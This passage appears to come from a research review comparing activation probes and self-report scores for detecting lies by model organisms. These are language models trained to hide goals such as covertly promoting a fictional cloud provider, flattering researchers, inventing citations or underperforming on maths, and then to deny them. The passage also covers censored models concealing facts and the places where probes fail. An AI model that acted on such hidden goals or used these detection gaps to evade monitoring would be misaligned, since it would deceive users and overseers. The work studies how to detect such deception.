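Hollinsworth and colleagues retested these organisms with probes trained on far more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts have a knowing falsehood in the last reply. In nearly all of them, one can tell from the context or common knowledge whether the reply is false, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

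About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. An assistant might first give an honest or a false answer, and then reply "Yes" or "No" when the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" This gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | True |
| Honest | "No" | False |
| False | "Yes" | False |
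| False | "No" | True |

To succeed on these transcripts, a probe has to relate the reply to what came before, because detecting the word "Yes" or the falsehood in the first answer isn't enough. Most of the other transcripts contain replies that models wrote while playing deception games, following instructions to lie, or continuing in the role of a disreputable assistant. The dataset is still largely artificial, and only 5.5% of it includes written reasoning.

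The probes use hidden states from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. The largest, a small transformer called the axial probe, processes every token of the last question and reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues developed the probes largely to monitor AI agents. On one benchmark, the best probe detected hidden side tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that used only the agents' actions.

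The test on hidden goals used the seven organisms built on the newer Qwen, plus an eighth. The probes were trained separately for each organism, using its hidden states on the FIBS transcripts and no examples of its own secret. Each organism then answered questions about its own goal and the others' goals. An organism is lying when it denies its own goal, but not when it denies another's.

After each denial, they removed the reasoning from the conversation and asked "Did you respond truthfully?" They then computed the contrast score, which is the probe's score for "Yes." minus its score for "No." The self-report logit is based on the same question but uses only the probabilities the organism gives to the two replies. The table shows each method's AUROC and the share of lies it caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

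| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Probe, lies caught | Self-report, lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
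| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and it nearly failed only on the maths organism. Probe size hardly mattered here. Linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe.

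Even so, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies. If 1% of an organism's denials were lies and the probe flagged 2% of the honest ones, only about one in six flagged denials would be lies.

### The same denial, true and false

The eighth organism can be used to compare true and false versions of the same denial. Its prompt includes the user's account type, enterprise or free. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. They trained it to behave like the original model with free users. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free users.

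In one comparison, two organisms both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, so a reader can't tell the lies from the true denials by the text alone. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%. Some difference between the organisms' hidden states is expected because their weights differ. But the probe was not trained to tell organisms apart, so the difference it detected must resemble the one between true and false replies in FIBS.

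A comparison within the Bird Labs organism is stricter, because the weights stay the same and only one line of the prompt changes. The user asks whether the model is supposed to work a company's name into its advice, and the model says no to both enterprise customers and free users. The contrast score was +7.50 for the enterprise customer, where the denial is a lie, and −14.34 for the free user, where it is true. FIBS contains nothing about Bird Labs or its customers, so the probe couldn't have learned to associate the word "enterprise" with lying.

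Across all the questions, the probe separated the organism's lies to enterprise customers from its honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, denials of the Bird Labs goal are honest too, so a perfect lie detector should have an AUROC of 0.5, but the probe's was 0.745. Its score therefore depends partly on the question's topic, although it flagged only 2% of these honest denials at the threshold used for enterprise customers.

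### Words against probabilities

The self-report logit, which requires no training data or access to hidden states, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. Each method did better on four organisms. These results don't support the idea that such lies can be detected only from inside the model.

A model organism can deny its goal in writing while its output probabilities still reveal something. Suppose it answers "Did you respond truthfully?" with "Yes" at 98% after an honest denial and at 80% after a lie. It would usually write "Yes" in both cases, but the self-report logit (the log-odds of "No") rises from −3.89 to −1.39, enough to rank the lie above the honest answer. The mismatch in this case is between the model's written answer and its own output probabilities.

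This also affects how to combine the two signals. Suppose the probe gives a 90% chance that the honest denial is true and a 30% chance that the lie is true. The disagreement score subtracts the probe's log-odds from those of the model's reply:

| Denial | Stated confidence in "Yes" | Probe | Disagreement score | Sum of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 90% | 1.69 | 6.09 |
| Lie | 80% | 30% | 2.23 | 0.54 |

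Both signals point towards the lie, so subtracting one from the other partly cancels them and leaves the two denials only 0.54 apart, compared with 5.55 when the signals are added. A mismatch score works best when stated confidence stays high during a lie, but in these organisms stated confidence tended to fall. The probe and the self-report logit fail on different organisms, which suggests that adding them could help, though Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report doing so.

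The self-report results are strong, but Cooney and colleagues' log-probability classifier had an AUROC of only 0.62 on trained lies. That classifier uses 50 unrelated questions, while the self-report logit comes from a single question about the reply itself. The output probabilities seem to have contained a signal that the unrelated questions mostly failed to bring out, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different honest answers for comparison.

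The wording of a direct question matters too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model admitted to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, it judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

### Why the two studies differ

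Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from their measures. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, with a threshold set on ordinary requests, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. When Hollinsworth and colleagues do set a threshold for an organism, they use its own honest denials, which an auditor could do only by knowing which denials were honest.

The results still differ when both are measured by AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the model organisms common to both studies. This time they left the reasoning in the conversation and asked no follow-up question.

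| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Linear probes on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with hidden aims or habits | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Two that assume a gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| **Median** | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

The linear probes in the last column used the same FIBS data as the axial probe, and the range covers four layers. The best had a median of 0.86, so using many layers and tokens accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the medians. The remaining 0.11 or less could come from the larger dataset or from other differences. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer Qwen and wrote some of the questions themselves.

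The reasoning may also have helped the axial probe. The secret appears in the reasoning for every lie, and the hidden states at the denial can retain that information. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the axial probe's AUROC on the gender organisms was only 0.81 and 0.83. The honest answers in that test also differed somewhat, so removing the reasoning may not explain the whole drop.

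### The organism that fails at maths

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe misses the maths organism's lies because the organism may not fully believe it has the goal when someone asks about it. Its reasoning tends to include phrases like "I am trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms write "I know the user is female". They also asked an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, whether each organism had responded truthfully. The oracle too did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.80.

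They then put a maths question and the organism's own answer before the question about its goal. If the answer showed the hidden behaviour, the prompt included an example of the organism underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversation now includes the bad maths answer, which is evidence that the denial is false. The probe was trained on falsehoods of exactly this kind, and a person who checked the sum could also become suspicious. The test shows that the probe works when the context contains such evidence, but it doesn't show that the probe should have left the denial unflagged without it.

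Other results suggest that the probe did miss something. The researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning stated the goal, and both the self-report logit and the oracle separated these lies from honest denials better than the probe did. If every missed lie counts as a case in which the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe.

### Politically censored models

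Some models hide information even though no researcher trained them to do so for a test. Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. They collected 90 questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

The models sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge. The researchers found stronger evidence by training one model, with about eight billion parameters, on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. The share of the facts it revealed over ten attempts per question rose from 26% to 73%. The examples couldn't have taught the model those facts, so it must already have known them.

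Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on the same questions with five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model. They gave the probes no information about censorship. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has two billion parameters. The self-report logit's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and was perfect on Kimi K3. For at least some of these models, unlike the model organisms, the hidden states were clearly more useful than the model's answer about itself.

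However, these were only the clearest cases, because the researchers used a judge model to rate how deceptive each answer was from 0 to 100 and kept only answers above 90 or below 10. This left out 81% to 92% of the answers. The honest answers for each model came from between 2 and 22 questions, so a probe could have scored higher by detecting differences in subject. The researchers also didn't separately check that the model knew the truth for each question.

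Casademunt and colleagues found hidden states less useful. Their linear probes did worse than the model's own judgement of its answers on Qwen3-32B and about equally well on the smaller model. They trained these probes on 306 pairs of examples, far fewer than in FIBS, and included answers that were less clearly true or false. Either difference could explain why the studies' results differ.

### When the goal is inactive

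An auditor who questions the Bird Labs model organism from a free account gets a denial, which the probe correctly classifies as honest, but the same model will promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a rule that applies only when the prompt says "enterprise". In either case, a lie detector finds nothing until the auditor happens to use a prompt that activates the goal.

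Researchers disagree about whether such a denial is a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context, while some earlier studies require only that the model believe the contrary in some context. The stricter definition is better for evaluating a probe, because a probe reads only the hidden states of the current conversation. The looser definition is closer to what an auditor needs to know about the model's weights.

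A harmful belief can also be active and sincere. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model with a sincere but wrong belief has no internal conflict for a probe to detect.
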